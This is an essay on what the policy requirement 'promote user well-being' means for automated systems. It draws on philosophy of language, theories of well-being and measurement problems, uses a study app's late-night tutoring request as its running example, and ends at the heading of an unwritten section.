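# Ambiguous value-laden requirements: what "promote user well-being" means and how automated systems should respond to it

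## What kind of unclear term "well-being" is

A value-laden requirement is one that nobody can apply without judging what is good. Companies put such requirements, like "be fair" and "promote user well-being", into the policies that govern their software. People have always had to interpret this kind of wording, and now software does too. A policy-processing system extracts rules from a written policy, checks whether conduct complies with it, or acts on it directly. Each of these tasks requires a reading, which is a single interpretation precise enough to apply to a case.

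Suppose a study app's policy contains the line "promote user well-being", and at 2 a.m. a 19-year-old student asks the app's assistant to quiz her until 6 for an exam that starts at 9. The assistant could do as she asks, because the exam matters to her and an adult may decide how to spend her own night. It could urge her to go to bed, since she would otherwise sit the exam on two hours' sleep or none. Or it could offer a shorter session, say until 3, on the topics she most often gets wrong. A sensible person could defend any of these as promoting her well-being, and the policy line gives no way to choose among them. It does rule out some conduct, such as insulting her for starting late, which would breach it on every reading.

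Most people would call a requirement like "promote user well-being" ambiguous. Philosophers and linguists use that word more narrowly and distinguish several kinds of unclarity. The distinction is useful because the kinds have different remedies.

### Ambiguity, generality and vagueness

A word is ambiguous in the strict sense when it has two or more distinct meanings, as "bank" does. Sennet, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011), describes some tests for this. One is to apply a word to something and deny it in the same sentence. "That bank isn't a bank" is awkward but can be true, whereas "she is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" is a contradiction, even though an aunt can come from either side of the family. Another test is to apply a single use of the word to two things. Colours can be light and feathers can be light, but "the colours and the feathers are light"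 sounds like a pun. "Sleep and a good mark promote the student's well-being" does not, so by this test "well-being" is not ambiguous. Sennet warns that the tests work well only in clear cases, but the result suggests that "well-being" has one meaning that covers several things.

A general term has one clear meaning but leaves out a detail. Sennet's example is a traveller with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto who announces a visit to "one of my sisters". The listener understands every word but cannot tell which city the traveller will visit. A test for generality is whether the speaker could supply the missing detail by stating a fact, without explaining what any word means.

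Vague terms, such as "bald" and "heap", have borderline cases that their meaning does not settle. The usual test for vagueness is to change a case in tiny steps. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* describes a puzzle in which ten thousand grains make a heap and removing one grain never changes that, yet one grain is not a heap. The mathematician Émile Borel thought such questions are badly put if they demand a yes or no answer. "Well-being" is vague in the same way. One more flashcard at 2 a.m. does the student no harm, and neither does the next one, but if she continues until 6 a.m. she loses a night's sleep.

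In *Persistent Questions*, the first chapter of *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a source of doubt besides differences of degree. The standard case of a term may be a bundle of features that normally occur together, and when one is missing, it can be unclear whether the term still applies. For example, people may doubt whether a flying boat is a "vessel". Well-being is also a bundle, with aspects that include mood, health, relationships, achievement and self-direction. On an ordinary day, these go together closely enough that nobody has to decide which of them the word refers to. On the night before an exam, however, staying up to study may help a student's achievement but harm their health.

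Software researchers draw the lines differently. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, count vagueness as one of four types of ambiguity and define it by the omission of necessary details, which a philosopher would call generality. In their example a programmer has to return "the product of the digits" of a number. Given 3526, a program that multiplies all the digits returns 180, and one that multiplies only the odd digits returns 15. Whatever one thinks of the labels, their formal criterion is useful. Let 𝕀(R) be the set of plausible interpretations of a requirement R, and let F_I(x) be the output that interpretation I gives for input x. They treat R as ambiguous only when

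∃ I, I′ ∈ 𝕀(R) and ∃ x such that F_I(x) ≠ F_I′(x).

Loose wording does no damage until a case arises where its readings lead to different responses. The student's request at 2 a.m. is such a case, but if she had asked for ten flashcards at four in the afternoon, every plausible reading of the policy would have led to the same ten flashcards.

### Open texture

People can sharpen a vague term by agreement. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) suggests calling a man "tall" if and only if he is at least 1.835 metres tall. The paper also discusses the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who argued in 1945 that such sharpening is never complete. A term can be definite in every case so far and still leave an unforeseen case undecided, which Waismann called open texture. If the cat next door grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, the way people have used "cat"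 would not settle whether it was a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species.

Simon Blackburn, whom Shapiro and Roberts quote, gives a less fanciful example. "Mother" is not a vague word, but it becomes hard to apply once one woman can supply the ovum, another carry the foetus and another rear the child. A term has open texture if someone can describe a possible case, however remote, that past usage and the facts together would leave undecided. The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami disputes how Waismann separated open texture from vagueness. He argues that Waismann confuses points about meaning with points about knowledge, and wrongly treats open texture as the possibility of vagueness.

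Hart applied the idea to law. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he considers a rule that no vehicle may enter a park. The rule plainly covers motor-cars, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart traced this doubt to two handicaps that all rule-makers share. They don't know what cases will arise, and their aims are therefore indeterminate. The people who banned vehicles had not decided how much quiet to give up so that children could play, because the question had not come up. Whoever applies the rule to the toy car makes that decision for the first time.

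The study app's policy may well have the same gap. If the company pictured students revising after dinner when it wrote the policy, it formed no intention about 2 a.m. that an interpreter could recover. A rule's purpose can still help, as the legal theorist Lon Fuller argued against Hart. In his example, local patriots want to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that a ban on vehicles should stop the memorial. Likewise, if the company wrote its well-being line to stop designers from chasing screen time, that purpose is relevant to a four-hour session in the middle of the night, though much less so to how to weigh a student's exam against her sleep.

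### Contested and thick terms

Better drafting helps least with a contested concept, one whose correct use competent speakers dispute because they disagree about what is valuable. The idea comes from the philosopher W. B. Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). Gallie wrote that two people who argue about whether a picture is painted in oils normally agree on what "painted in oils" means, so examining the paint can end the argument. Two people who argue about whether the picture is a work of art may not agree on what "work of art" means. A simple test for a contested concept is whether the dispute would survive if both sides had all the facts.

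Gallie explained the structure of these disputes with an invented sport, something like skittles. Each team bowls in its own style, and one relies on speed, another on direction, others on swerve or spin. There are no points or judges. The champions are the team that plays best, and every team's supporters claim the title for their own side. Gallie drew several conditions for a contested concept from this example. The concept credits someone with a valued achievement. The achievement has several parts, which people can rank in different orders without absurdity, and new circumstances can change what counts as achieving it. The rival parties also know that others contest their use of the word, and they use the word against one another.

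Most of this carries over if the aspects of well-being replace the bowling styles. A parent who ranks health first and a student who ranks the exam first can both use "well-being" competently, and each can see what the other means. The fit is imperfect, though. Gallie's own examples were religion, art, democracy and social justice. He also required that all sides trace their use back to a shared exemplar, such as a religious tradition, and it is hard to name one for well-being. The competition between the sides must also plausibly help to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved. Gallie used these two conditions to distinguish contested concepts from merely confused ones.

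Splitting "well-being" into health, achievement and its other parts would help people see what they disagree about, but it wouldn't settle the disagreement. A sceptic might advise drafters to split the term because it muddles several concepts, but someone would still have to decide how much of each the assistant should pursue in a given situation.

Facts do not end such disputes partly because "well-being" is a thick term, one that both describes and evaluates. Pekka Väyrynen's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contrasts "selfish" with "bad". Almost any act can be bad, but a selfish act has to involve some priority for oneself over others. Bernard Williams, who introduced the label "thick" in 1985, described applying such concepts as both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". Philosophers disagree about whether the evaluation is part of a thick word's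 meaning or only part of how people commonly use it. The difference hardly matters for a policy, since an author who writes "promote well-being" is recommending something either way.

In *Democratising Measurement*, Alexandrova and Fabian (2022) check well-being against the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's three-part definition of a thick concept: facts guide its use, conclusions about what to do follow from it, and interests and values determine what falls under it. In the student's case, how long she has been awake and how much of the syllabus she knows are facts, while whether a better mark is worth a wretched morning is a question of value. Alexandrova (2018) calls statements that combine the two "mixed claims". Her example is "unemployment negatively impacts well-being", and "revising all night harms well-being" is another. A sleep laboratory could measure how the lost hours affect recall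 and mood. Those results would matter a good deal, but they would not show how to weigh that loss against the exam.

"Well-being" is mainly vague and contested, with some open texture, and a dictionary cannot settle what the policy requires. A dictionary entry records that people use the word for such things as health and happiness, but it doesn't rank them, and philosophers' theories of well-being disagree about the ranking. A company can stipulate a technical meaning, such as a score on a questionnaire. Alexandrova and Fabian list stipulation among researchers' options, alongside making the value judgement in-house and reaching it through a legitimate political process that includes the people affected. They favour the political process where public policy is at stake. Stipulation produces agreement about the word, but it also means that someone at the company has chosen, perhaps without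 noticing, what counts as good for the student.

### The other words in the phrase

"Promote" and "user" are also unclear, mostly because they are general. An assistant might promote well-being by giving information, suggesting a better plan or refusing a request, and it might aim to raise well-being as far as possible or only to avoid lowering it. "User" could mean this student or everyone who has the app. A ban on sessions after midnight might suit most users but be useless to a nurse who studies after a late shift. "User" also doesn't specify a time span, so it could mean the student at 2 a.m., at 9 a.m. or over her whole life.

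If "promote" can mean advise or refuse, "user" can mean one user or all users, the time span can be tonight or a lifetime, and any of five aspects of well-being can come first, the phrase already has 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 40 readings. Many of these readings would lead to the same response to most requests. The policy's author could remove much of the variety with a sentence defining "promote" and another defining "user". Defining "well-being", however, requires a decision about value, and probably further decisions as new cases turn up.

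### Three jobs for a policy-processing system

The right response also depends on what the system is doing with the policy. Before launch, the company might use it to turn the policy into rules engineers can build, while the policy's author is still available to answer questions. Yang and colleagues observe that human developers clarify an ambiguous requirement through back-and-forth discussion, whereas a language model usually has to turn it into a single program straight away. The models they tested often produced incompatible programs from the same wording. At this stage the system has a strong reason to ask, because asking takes little time and the answer governs every later case.

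After launch, a different system might check thousands of past sessions for compliance, with nobody to consult about any of them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models with judges, who also have to apply general language to cases its drafters did not foresee. As Hart (1958) put it in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, someone has to take responsibility for deciding whether the words cover the case. A reviewing system that stopped at every doubtful session would never finish. It needs a reading it can apply consistently, because two students who did the same thing should get the same verdict. However, a poor reading would then affect the whole batch.

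The assistant that talks to the student can ask her questions, but the policy's author is asleep. She can tell it when she last slept and how much of the material she has covered, and she is the best person to say what she wants from the night, but she can't say what the company meant by its policy. Each question also takes a little of the time she has left, and waiting for the author to wake up would in effect be refusing the session.

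## What well-being could mean

Philosophers use "well-being" for whatever is good for a person in itself, not merely as a means to something else. Money is good for a person because of what it buys, so it isn't part of her well-being. Well-being also differs from moral goodness. Roger Crisp, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, points out that a gift to charity may be morally good, but that leaves open whether it was good for the giver.

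In 1984 Derek Parfit sorted theories of well-being into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories, and most philosophers still use his classification. Many social scientists prefer a fourth theory, life satisfaction. The theories disagree more about why things are good for people than about which things are. A hedonist and a desire theorist may both count a pleasant evening as good for someone, the hedonist because it is pleasant and the desire theorist because the person wanted it. A study app's assistant would look for different facts at 2 a.m. depending on which theory it followed.

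### Hedonism

Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. For Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, the value of an experience depended on how long it lasted and how intense it was. In modern notation, if h(t) is how good or bad someone feels at time t, her well-being over a life of length T is

W = ∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt,

which is the area under a graph of her feelings.

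Hedonism is attractive because it is hard to see how anything could benefit a person who never feels any effect from it. Even some of its opponents accept this point. In *Two Puzzles*, Kraut (2024) argues that well-being consists of many goods, all of them features of felt experience. He cites Aristotle's remark that nobody would envy a virtuous person who slept through his entire life.

But Bentham's arithmetic has odd results. Crisp imagines a soul in heaven who must choose between eighty years as a human being and a life of any length as an oyster, which feels only a faint pleasure. If the human life is worth 100 units a year and the oyster's 0.01, the oyster's total is higher after 800,000 years. Some people accept that the oyster's life would then be better. John Stuart Mill avoided this conclusion by ranking some pleasures above others in quality, but critics reply that a hedonist who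 gives extra value to nobility is no longer counting only pleasantness.

The most famous objection to hedonism is the experience machine. Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, asked readers to imagine floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. The machine gives them any experiences they like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, and they believe it is all real while they are in the tank. Nozick thought that people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that nobody has manufactured. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, reduces the argument to two premises: plugging in would not be best for a person, and hedonism entails that it would be. Together they imply that hedonism is false.

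Some hedonists answer that people refuse the machine only because they fear a breakdown or prefer what they are used to. When philosophers change the story so that people learn they are already in a machine, many say they would rather stay. Bramble thinks this misses the point, since one can ask directly whether a machine that never fails would be best for a stranger. Crisp offers a better reply, suggesting that early humans who valued honesty and real accomplishment did better than those who didn't, so their descendants would find the machine repellent even if hedonism were true. Bramble asks which intuitions about well-being would survive this kind of explanation, which is a fair question because evolution presumably also gave people their conviction that pleasure is good. Crisp calls the argument a stand-off and objects to dismissing hedonism after a quick mention of the machine.

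An assistant that applied hedonism would estimate how the student will feel and for how long. It would consider how anxious she is now, how badly she copes without sleep and what would happen if she failed. The mark would matter only for its effect on her feelings. Four tense hours and a miserable morning might be worth it if failing meant a summer spent dreading the resit.

### Desire satisfaction

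Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. The thing she wants must actually happen, but she need not feel anything when it does. This explains what is wrong with the experience machine, because someone who wants to write a great novel doesn't get her wish by hallucinating one. The theory also leaves room for people to want different things. Economists adopted it because pleasures are hard to measure and compare, whereas choices seem to reveal preferences.

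Philosophers have revised the desire theory several times in response to counterexamples. The simplest version counts only present desires, but an angry adolescent who holds a gun to his head to punish his mother would not be better off if he pulled the trigger. A second version adds up fulfilled desires over a whole life. Against this, Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning. Anyone who took it would fulfil one more desire each day, yet there seems to be no reason to start. A "global" version gives priority to desires about the shape of one's life, such as not wanting to be an addict. Crisp's counterexample is an orphan who has lived in a monastery since early childhood and chooses to remain a monk because he has no idea what working as a cook or gardener outside would be like, even though he might be better off there.

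This leads to the informed version, in which the best life is the one a person would want if she knew all the relevant facts. Even this version faces a hard case from John Rawls, in which a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers think counting grass would be the best life for her, while others think the example refutes the theory.

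The most important objection for policy concerns adaptive preferences. People who have gone without something for long enough may stop wanting it. Gavran Miloš (2026), in *Capabilitarian Well-Being and the Limits of Contextualism*, discusses the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's example of women whose society expects them to forgo education, do all the housework and eat only after everyone else, so they often go hungry. If they no longer want schooling or enough food, a desire theory implies that their well-being is high.

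Crisp points out that a desire theory, even an informed one, can only credit people with the satisfaction of desires they actually have. This is a problem for desire theorists who reply that the women would want more if they knew what they were missing. Even if these theorists can discount desires based on mistakes, they can't count desires the women lack, and a theorist who says that food would benefit the women before they want it has more or less adopted an objective list. A more promising reply seems to be that deprivation frustrates other desires the women have. Few people adapt so completely that it frustrates nothing they want, and a woman who has given up on school may still wish she could read her son's letters. This reply is weaker the more thoroughly the women have adapted.

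On the simplest desire theory, quizzing the student until 6 promotes her well-being because she asked for it. On other desire theories, the assistant would need to know why she asked. She presumably wants to pass for the sake of something else, such as staying on her course. The assistant would also check whether she knows how a night without sleep affects recall, and whether she would still want the session if she did. Her preference may even be mildly adaptive. If everyone on her course stays up before exams, she may not have considered sleeping first.

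### Objective lists

Objective list theorists hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. *The Elements of Well-Being* lists pleasure, knowledge of important matters, friendship, significant achievement and autonomy. *Well-Being and Pluralism* (Mitchell and Alexandrova, 2020) gives the philosopher Guy Fletcher's list as an example: achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue.

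Such lists account for the cases that trouble the other theories. People in the experience machine have no real friends or achievements, and the women in Nussbaum's example have little knowledge or autonomy, whatever they have learned to want. Who decides what goes on the list is less clear. Perfectionists try to derive it from human nature. They include knowledge, for example, because acquiring it develops a human capacity. Others rely on considered judgement. Crisp thinks this is no special weakness, because hedonists and desire theorists must rely on it too.

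Critics call these theories elitist. It can seem arrogant to tell a teenager who hates school that education is good for him even if he never enjoys or wants it. Some theorists partly concede the point and say that the items on the list benefit only people who want or enjoy them. This hybrid view is less arrogant, but it brings back the problem of adaptive preferences, since education would again do nothing for a woman who had stopped wanting it. The better reply is that a theory of what is good for people doesn't justify imposing it on them. Someone could hold a very elitist view of well-being and still oppose all interference in other people's lives, and on some interpretations Mill came close to this. If autonomy is on the list, overriding a person's choice also deprives her of something that is good for her.

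Working from a list, the assistant would ask whether the student is coming to understand her subject or only memorising it for the morning, and whether this exam is a real achievement or a formality. It would also consider the lunch with friends that she is likely to sleep through, and give some weight to her making the decision herself, even if she decides badly.

### Life satisfaction

According to life satisfaction theories, someone has well-being when she is authentically satisfied with her life as a whole. The main argument for these theories is that each person judges her life by her own standards. Mitchell and Alexandrova report that researchers praise the idea as simple and democratic. A survey can also ask about life satisfaction in one question. But Mitchell and Alexandrova doubt that people can sum up so much information about their lives, or that the resulting judgement reflects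 well-being more than culture.

Satisfaction can also rest on a mistake. Returning to the experience machine in 1989, Nozick described a man who is proud of his art and his family, though the critics only pretend to admire his work, his wife is unfaithful and his children detest him. This man would say that he was very satisfied. The word "authentically" is meant to exclude cases like his. L. W. Sumner, who developed the theory, required that a person's satisfaction be informed and her own, which rules out satisfaction that depends on deception or social pressure. This is a good answer, but it makes the theory look less distinctive. A working paper from the Happier Lives Institute argues that life satisfaction theories are indistinguishable from the global desire theory, and there does seem to be little difference between being satisfied with one's life and judging that it matches what one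 wants from it.

One night will rarely change how satisfied the student is with her life, so an assistant that followed this theory would mostly need to find out what the exam means to her. If she has wanted to be a vet since she was ten and needs this mark, the night could matter a great deal. Her own judgement at 2 a.m. may be unreliable, though, because tired, frightened people tend to think everything depends on tomorrow.

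### Does the context settle the meaning?

Anna Alexandrova thinks the search for a single theory of well-being is misguided. In *Fitting Science To Values And Values To Science*, Alexandrova (2017) observes that a close friend who asks "how are you?" is asking about everything that matters in a person's life, while a doctor who asks it at an annual check-up is asking about health. Researchers on national well-being consider things such as the sustainable use of resources. On her view, "well-being" properly refers to different things in these contexts, so the friend, the doctor and the researcher don't need a shared theory.

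*Against contextualism about prudential discourse* (Fletcher, 2019) quotes Alexandrova's main example at length. A heavily pregnant woman called Masha slips on the ice, and a stranger sees that she can get home and judges that she is all right. Over dinner, a friend hears about her abandoned PhD and her partner's insecure job and concludes that she is not doing well. A social worker notes her savings and supportive family and decides that she is fine. Alexandrova concludes that the context affects both which goods count towards "doing well" and how much of them Masha needs.

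She proposes "mid-level" theories instead of a general one, each covering a particular kind of person in particular circumstances. She and Ramesh Raghavan, a public health scientist, developed one for children, in which childhood is both preparation for adulthood and valuable in itself. A company could write a similar theory for students, and would probably run into the same tension, since students' time at university prepares them for later life but is also part of their lives.

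Fletcher accepts that the threshold for "doing well" varies. A visitor can truthfully tell a patient that he is "doing really well" a few days after a serious accident. But Fletcher denies that the meaning of "well-being" changes. If it did, the stranger could say "Masha is doing OK" and the friend could reply "Yes, and Masha is not doing OK" without sounding odd. Instead, the friend would say "No, she isn't", and the stranger would fall back on saying that she was all right physically. Fletcher concludes that they are talking about different aspects of one thing. He compares them to an electrician who checks the wiring and reports that a flat is safe, but who would admit, if pressed, that he had checked only the wiring.

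Fletcher's account fits better with how people talk, and with the linguistic tests that suggest "well-being" has a single meaning. The two accounts may differ only slightly, since Alexandrova allows in *Is there a single concept of well-being?* that all talk of well-being may share a conceptual core, but the difference affects what the assistant should say. If Fletcher is right, an assistant that has considered only the exam should tell the student that a night of revision might improve her mark and that it hasn't considered her health, rather than tell her that the revision is "good for her".

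Whichever account of meaning is correct, Alexandrova's approach dissolves some disputes. A doctor and a statistician can assess well-being differently without contradicting each other, because they have different jobs. The study app's job is less clear. If it is a tutor, the context favours achievement, but if the company has presented it as a companion, its position is closer to the friend's. A parent and a student who disagreed about whether sleep or the exam should come first would now disagree about what kind of thing the app is, and therefore which context applies.

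Gavran Miloš raises a related worry that without a shared concept, nobody has a standard for criticising a local definition. A company could declare that student well-being means minutes of study per day. But in an interview with 3:16, *On the Science of Wellbeing*, Alexandrova says that a definition has to suit the needs of the people it covers, and that researchers should develop it with them. She also concedes that there could be a master theory that determines which theory applies in which context, and attributes the choice between her view and its rival to "philosophical sensibility".

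Moving the dispute is still useful, because a company can decide what its app is for, and tell its users, much more easily than it can settle what a good life is. But the company can't avoid the general question entirely. A student who types "I can't fail this, what should I do?" is asking what she would ask a friend, whatever the company intended the app for. To answer her, the assistant has to consider her life as a whole, which is what the general theories of well-being are about.

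### Where the theories agree and where they part

The theories often lead to the same advice. Alexandrova notes that philosophers might easily agree that pleasant experience and success in personal projects matter, and that they mostly argue about why. If the student has revised all term and is only nervous, sleep will probably make her feel better and help her get the mark she wants. She will achieve more and have less to regret, so going to bed is the better choice under all four theories. If she has skipped a topic that is certain to come up, and an hour's work on it would get her a pass, working for the hour is better under all four. In both cases the assistant needs to know about her revision and her sleep, but it does not need a theory of well-being.

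The theories can disagree when feeling good depends on a false belief. If the student asks for easy questions so that she will feel ready, even a hedonist would hesitate, because she will find out in the exam at 9 that she isn't. But someone who is learning Italian for fun, and will never take a test or go to Italy, might be happiest if the app always praised her accent. A simple hedonist would approve. An objective list theorist would object that she was not learning Italian, and a desire theorist would ask whether she wanted to speak it well or only to feel that she did.

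The theories also disagree about people who know exactly what they are giving up. A student might decide, with full information, to work until 6 every night and lose touch with her friends to come top of her year. Informed-desire theorists would say the assistant should help her, just as they would have to say it should help the mathematician count grass. An objective list theorist would count the lost friendships as a loss even if she never missed them, while a hedonist's judgment would depend on how she felt.

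The hardest case to notice is a student who has never expected to do well. She asks for just enough practice to barely pass, gets it and is content. If nothing ever leads her to want more, desire and life satisfaction theorists have little to object to, but an objective list theorist would say she is missing something worth having. An assistant that judged only by her requests and her mood would find nothing wrong.

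## Why well-being is hard to measure

Even if the study app's company settled on a theory of student well-being, it might still not know whether the app's all-night sessions promote it. To find out, the company would need to choose a construct (the particular attribute it will measure), choose indicators of that construct, collect data, and combine the data into a score. Later steps usually don't correct an earlier mistake, because a score can be calculated from bad data as easily as from good data.

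### From concept to number

A measure of student well-being could track mood, life satisfaction or how capable students feel. A hedonist would choose mood, while an objective list theorist would want to measure several things at once. The most likely mistake is to choose something related that is easier to measure, such as satisfaction with the app. A student may be very satisfied with an app even if it keeps her up all night.

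Nobody can observe mood directly, so the company needs proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what it cares about, such as questionnaire answers, hours of sleep or exam marks. The app's own logs are free, but they would show only that the student answered her last flashcard at 3:10, not whether she then slept or lay awake worrying.

The answers also depend on who is asked and when. If the questionnaire appears at the end of each session, students who gave up on the app in October never see it. The same student might give one answer at 2 a.m. and another at noon, once the exam is over, and it isn't obvious which answer the company should want.

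The last step, weighting the scores, can reverse the result by itself. Suppose students with access to night sessions average 8 out of 10 for achievement and 5 for health, and students without access average 6 and 8. With equal weights, students with access score lower overall, 6.5 against 7. If achievement carries 70% of the weight, they score higher, 7.1 against 6.6. Both calculations are correct, and the choice of weights is a moral question that can't be settled with the data.

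### Construct validity

A measure has construct validity to the degree that it captures the concept it is supposed to measure. Psychologists have to check this indirectly because they have no true reading of well-being to compare a questionnaire with. *Is Construct Validation Valid?* (Alexandrova and Haybron, 2016) describes the logic of this check. A measure passes if it starts from a plausible account of the construct, the pattern of people's answers suggests that the questions track it, and the scores fit what researchers already know about it.

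The Satisfaction with Life Scale, which the psychologist Ed Diener and his colleagues introduced in 1985, is a standard example. It has five items on how satisfied people are with their lives. Diener's team ran a factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding a few underlying dimensions behind many answers. A single factor accounted for 66% of the variance, so the five items seemed to measure one thing. The team then compared the scale with other measures. *Construct Validity of the Satisfaction with Life Scale* gives correlations of 0.62 to 0.68 with two older single-question measures. Among 53 elderly people in Illinois, the scores also correlated at 0.43 with ratings from a long interview.

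Alexandrova and Haybron note that a correlation of 0.43 is adequate by the standards of the discipline. It means that the interview ratings account for about 18% of the variation in the scores (0.43 squared). The interviewers were also rating how active people remained and how inclined they were to direct their own learning, which is not the same as being satisfied with life.

Alexandrova and Haybron accept the logic. They compare it to the history of the thermometer, in which scientists refined the concept of temperature and the instruments together, using each to correct the other. But they object that the practice is "theory avoidant", because researchers rely on correlations and neglect the question of what well-being is.

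Correlations are a weak test of whether a measure of well-being is valid, because nearly everything people associate with well-being correlates with nearly everything else. Alexandrova and Haybron imagine two measures that both correlate with money, relationships, health and work, but one correlates more closely with relationships and the other with money. Both could pass as valid even if one of them were wrong. Similarly, in one global survey, people's evaluations of their lives followed material prosperity more closely, while their reported feelings depended more on whether they had friends to count on, had learned something or had been treated with respect the day before. More correlations would not settle which measure is better. Some researchers prefer life evaluations because they respond more to income and good government, but if hedonism is true, perhaps well-being doesn't depend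 very much on income and the measure of feelings is the better one.

Avoiding theory can also lead researchers to ask about the wrong things. The Positive and Negative Affect Scale (PANAS) is a popular 20-item questionnaire about mood. Its designers began with a long list of English mood words and used factor analysis to cut any that added little statistically. "Attentive", "alert" and "determined" survived, but joy, sadness, tranquillity and weariness are missing. After studying until 4 a.m. on three coffees, the student could truthfully report that she felt attentive, alert and determined, but no item would let her report that she was exhausted.

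Alexandrova and Haybron propose a further condition, normative validity, which a measure has if it respects what makes the construct important for well-being. They admit that this asks a lot of psychologists, since philosophers disagree about how much life satisfaction matters. They suggest that it should at least count against a measure if no theory of well-being treats its construct as important. In *Is Well-being a Number?*, Alexandrova objects that psychometrics hides value judgements by turning a philosophical problem into a technical one.

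None of this proves that the existing scales are bad, and the two philosophers did not try to document how often the problem occurs. But a company buying a questionnaire might assume that "validated" means more than it does. The company can expect a validated scale to measure something fairly consistently, though someone still has to argue that what it measures matters to students.

### Can anyone average happiness?

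Even a good questionnaire produces answers such as "pretty happy", which companies and governments usually turn into numbers and average. The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* explains that this requires each step on the scale to represent the same amount of happiness, and the numbers to mean the same thing for different people and at different times. If the answers are merely ordinal, they rank people without showing how much happier one person is than another.

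Suppose ten students with night sessions (group A) and ten without (group B) report how happy they are:

| Answer | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Not too happy | 3 | 1 |
| Pretty happy | 2 | 7 |
| Very happy | 5 | 2 |

If the answers score 1, 2 and 3, group A averages 2.2 and group B 2.1, so the students with night sessions look happier. But the scores 1, 5 and 6 put the answers in the same order, and with them group A averages 4.3 and group B 4.8. For any scores v₁ < v₂ < v₃,

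mean(A) − mean(B) = 0.3(v₃ − v₂) − 0.2(v₂ − v₁).

Group A is therefore happier on average only if the step from "pretty" to "very" happy is more than two thirds as large as the step from "not too" to "pretty" happy. The students' answers don't show how large either step is.

Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* that, without strong extra assumptions, researchers can almost never use these scales to say which of two groups is happier on average. Each answer covers a range of happiness, so two students who both tick "very happy" may differ a great deal. Bond and Lang stress that the problem remains even if everybody uses the words in exactly the same way.

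Economists often make an extra assumption. In a method called ordered probit, they suppose that underlying happiness h follows a bell curve in each group, and estimate the curve's mean μ and standard deviation σ from the answers. Say that group A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while group B has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Group A appears to be ahead. However, nothing in the data shows that happiness is h rather than eʰ, which puts every student in the same order and fits the answers equally well. The mean of eʰ is

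e^(μ + σ²/2),

which comes to e^1.5 ≈ 4.48 for group A and e^1.52 ≈ 4.57 for group B. Now group B is ahead, because stretching the top of the scale favours the group with more very happy people. Some such transformation is available unless the two groups' variances are exactly equal. Bond and Lang examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and rejected the conditions for ranking groups without such assumptions. Their earlier slides apply the argument to trends in men's and women's happiness and to the Easterlin paradox, the puzzle that countries do not seem to get happier over time as they get richer.

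*A Happy Probability* (2024) suggests asking how close the scales come to having equal steps, since a small departure might make no practical difference. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) compared people's scores with what they did later. They used about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed people over time, with 34 years of data from Germany, 25 from the UK and 20 from Australia. People who gave lower scores were more likely afterwards to leave a partner, job or neighbourhood, or to go to hospital. Kaiser and Oswald found that a single number for feelings predicted these outcomes better than a collection of socioeconomic facts about the person.

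The shape of the relationship bears on Bond and Lang's argument. Kaiser and Oswald found it fairly close to a straight line, so that a fall from 8 to 7 went with about the same increase in leaving as a fall from 4 to 3. This suggests that the steps on the scale are roughly equal, but it doesn't prove it. A one-point step could represent a larger change in feeling at the top of the scale than at the bottom, and the effect of feelings on actions could vary in a way that exactly cancels the difference. But it would be an odd coincidence for that to happen across jobs, partners and neighbourhoods in three countries. Kaiser cautions that nobody knows whether the result holds in low- and middle-income countries.

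Bond and Lang are right about the logic, but Kaiser and Oswald give a reason to doubt that the steps on the scale are very uneven. It would be sensible to report how uneven the steps would have to be to overturn a result. In the students' case, group A's lead disappears once the upper step shrinks to two thirds of the lower one. That is only modestly uneven, so a company should not base a policy on that lead.

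### IEEE 7010

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, has tried to make this kind of measurement a routine part of design. IEEE 7010-2020, its recommended practice for assessing how autonomous and intelligent systems affect human well-being, divides well-being into twelve domains. Some concern a person's own experience, such as affect, life satisfaction and psychological well-being, and others concern circumstances, such as health, education, work, community and the environment.

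Developers who follow the standard carry out a well-being impact assessment with five activities. They analyse the product and consult its users and other people it affects. They build a dashboard of indicators, using established surveys where they can. They then plan and collect the data, use the results to improve the product, and repeat the process. For the study app, the dashboard might include hours of sleep under health, marks and confidence in the material under education, and questions about stress under affect.

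The dashboard reports each domain separately, so it doesn't hide a choice of weights inside a single score. With it, the company also has to look at sleep, which its usage statistics would never have shown. But if marks rise and sleep falls, somebody still has to decide whether the night sessions should continue.

A dashboard also doesn't show what caused a change. If the company launches night sessions in April and students report more stress in May, the cause may be exams rather than the sessions. To separate the two, the company needs a comparison group of similar students who face the same exams without the sessions. Ideally, it would randomly assign students to the two groups.

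### Studies of users

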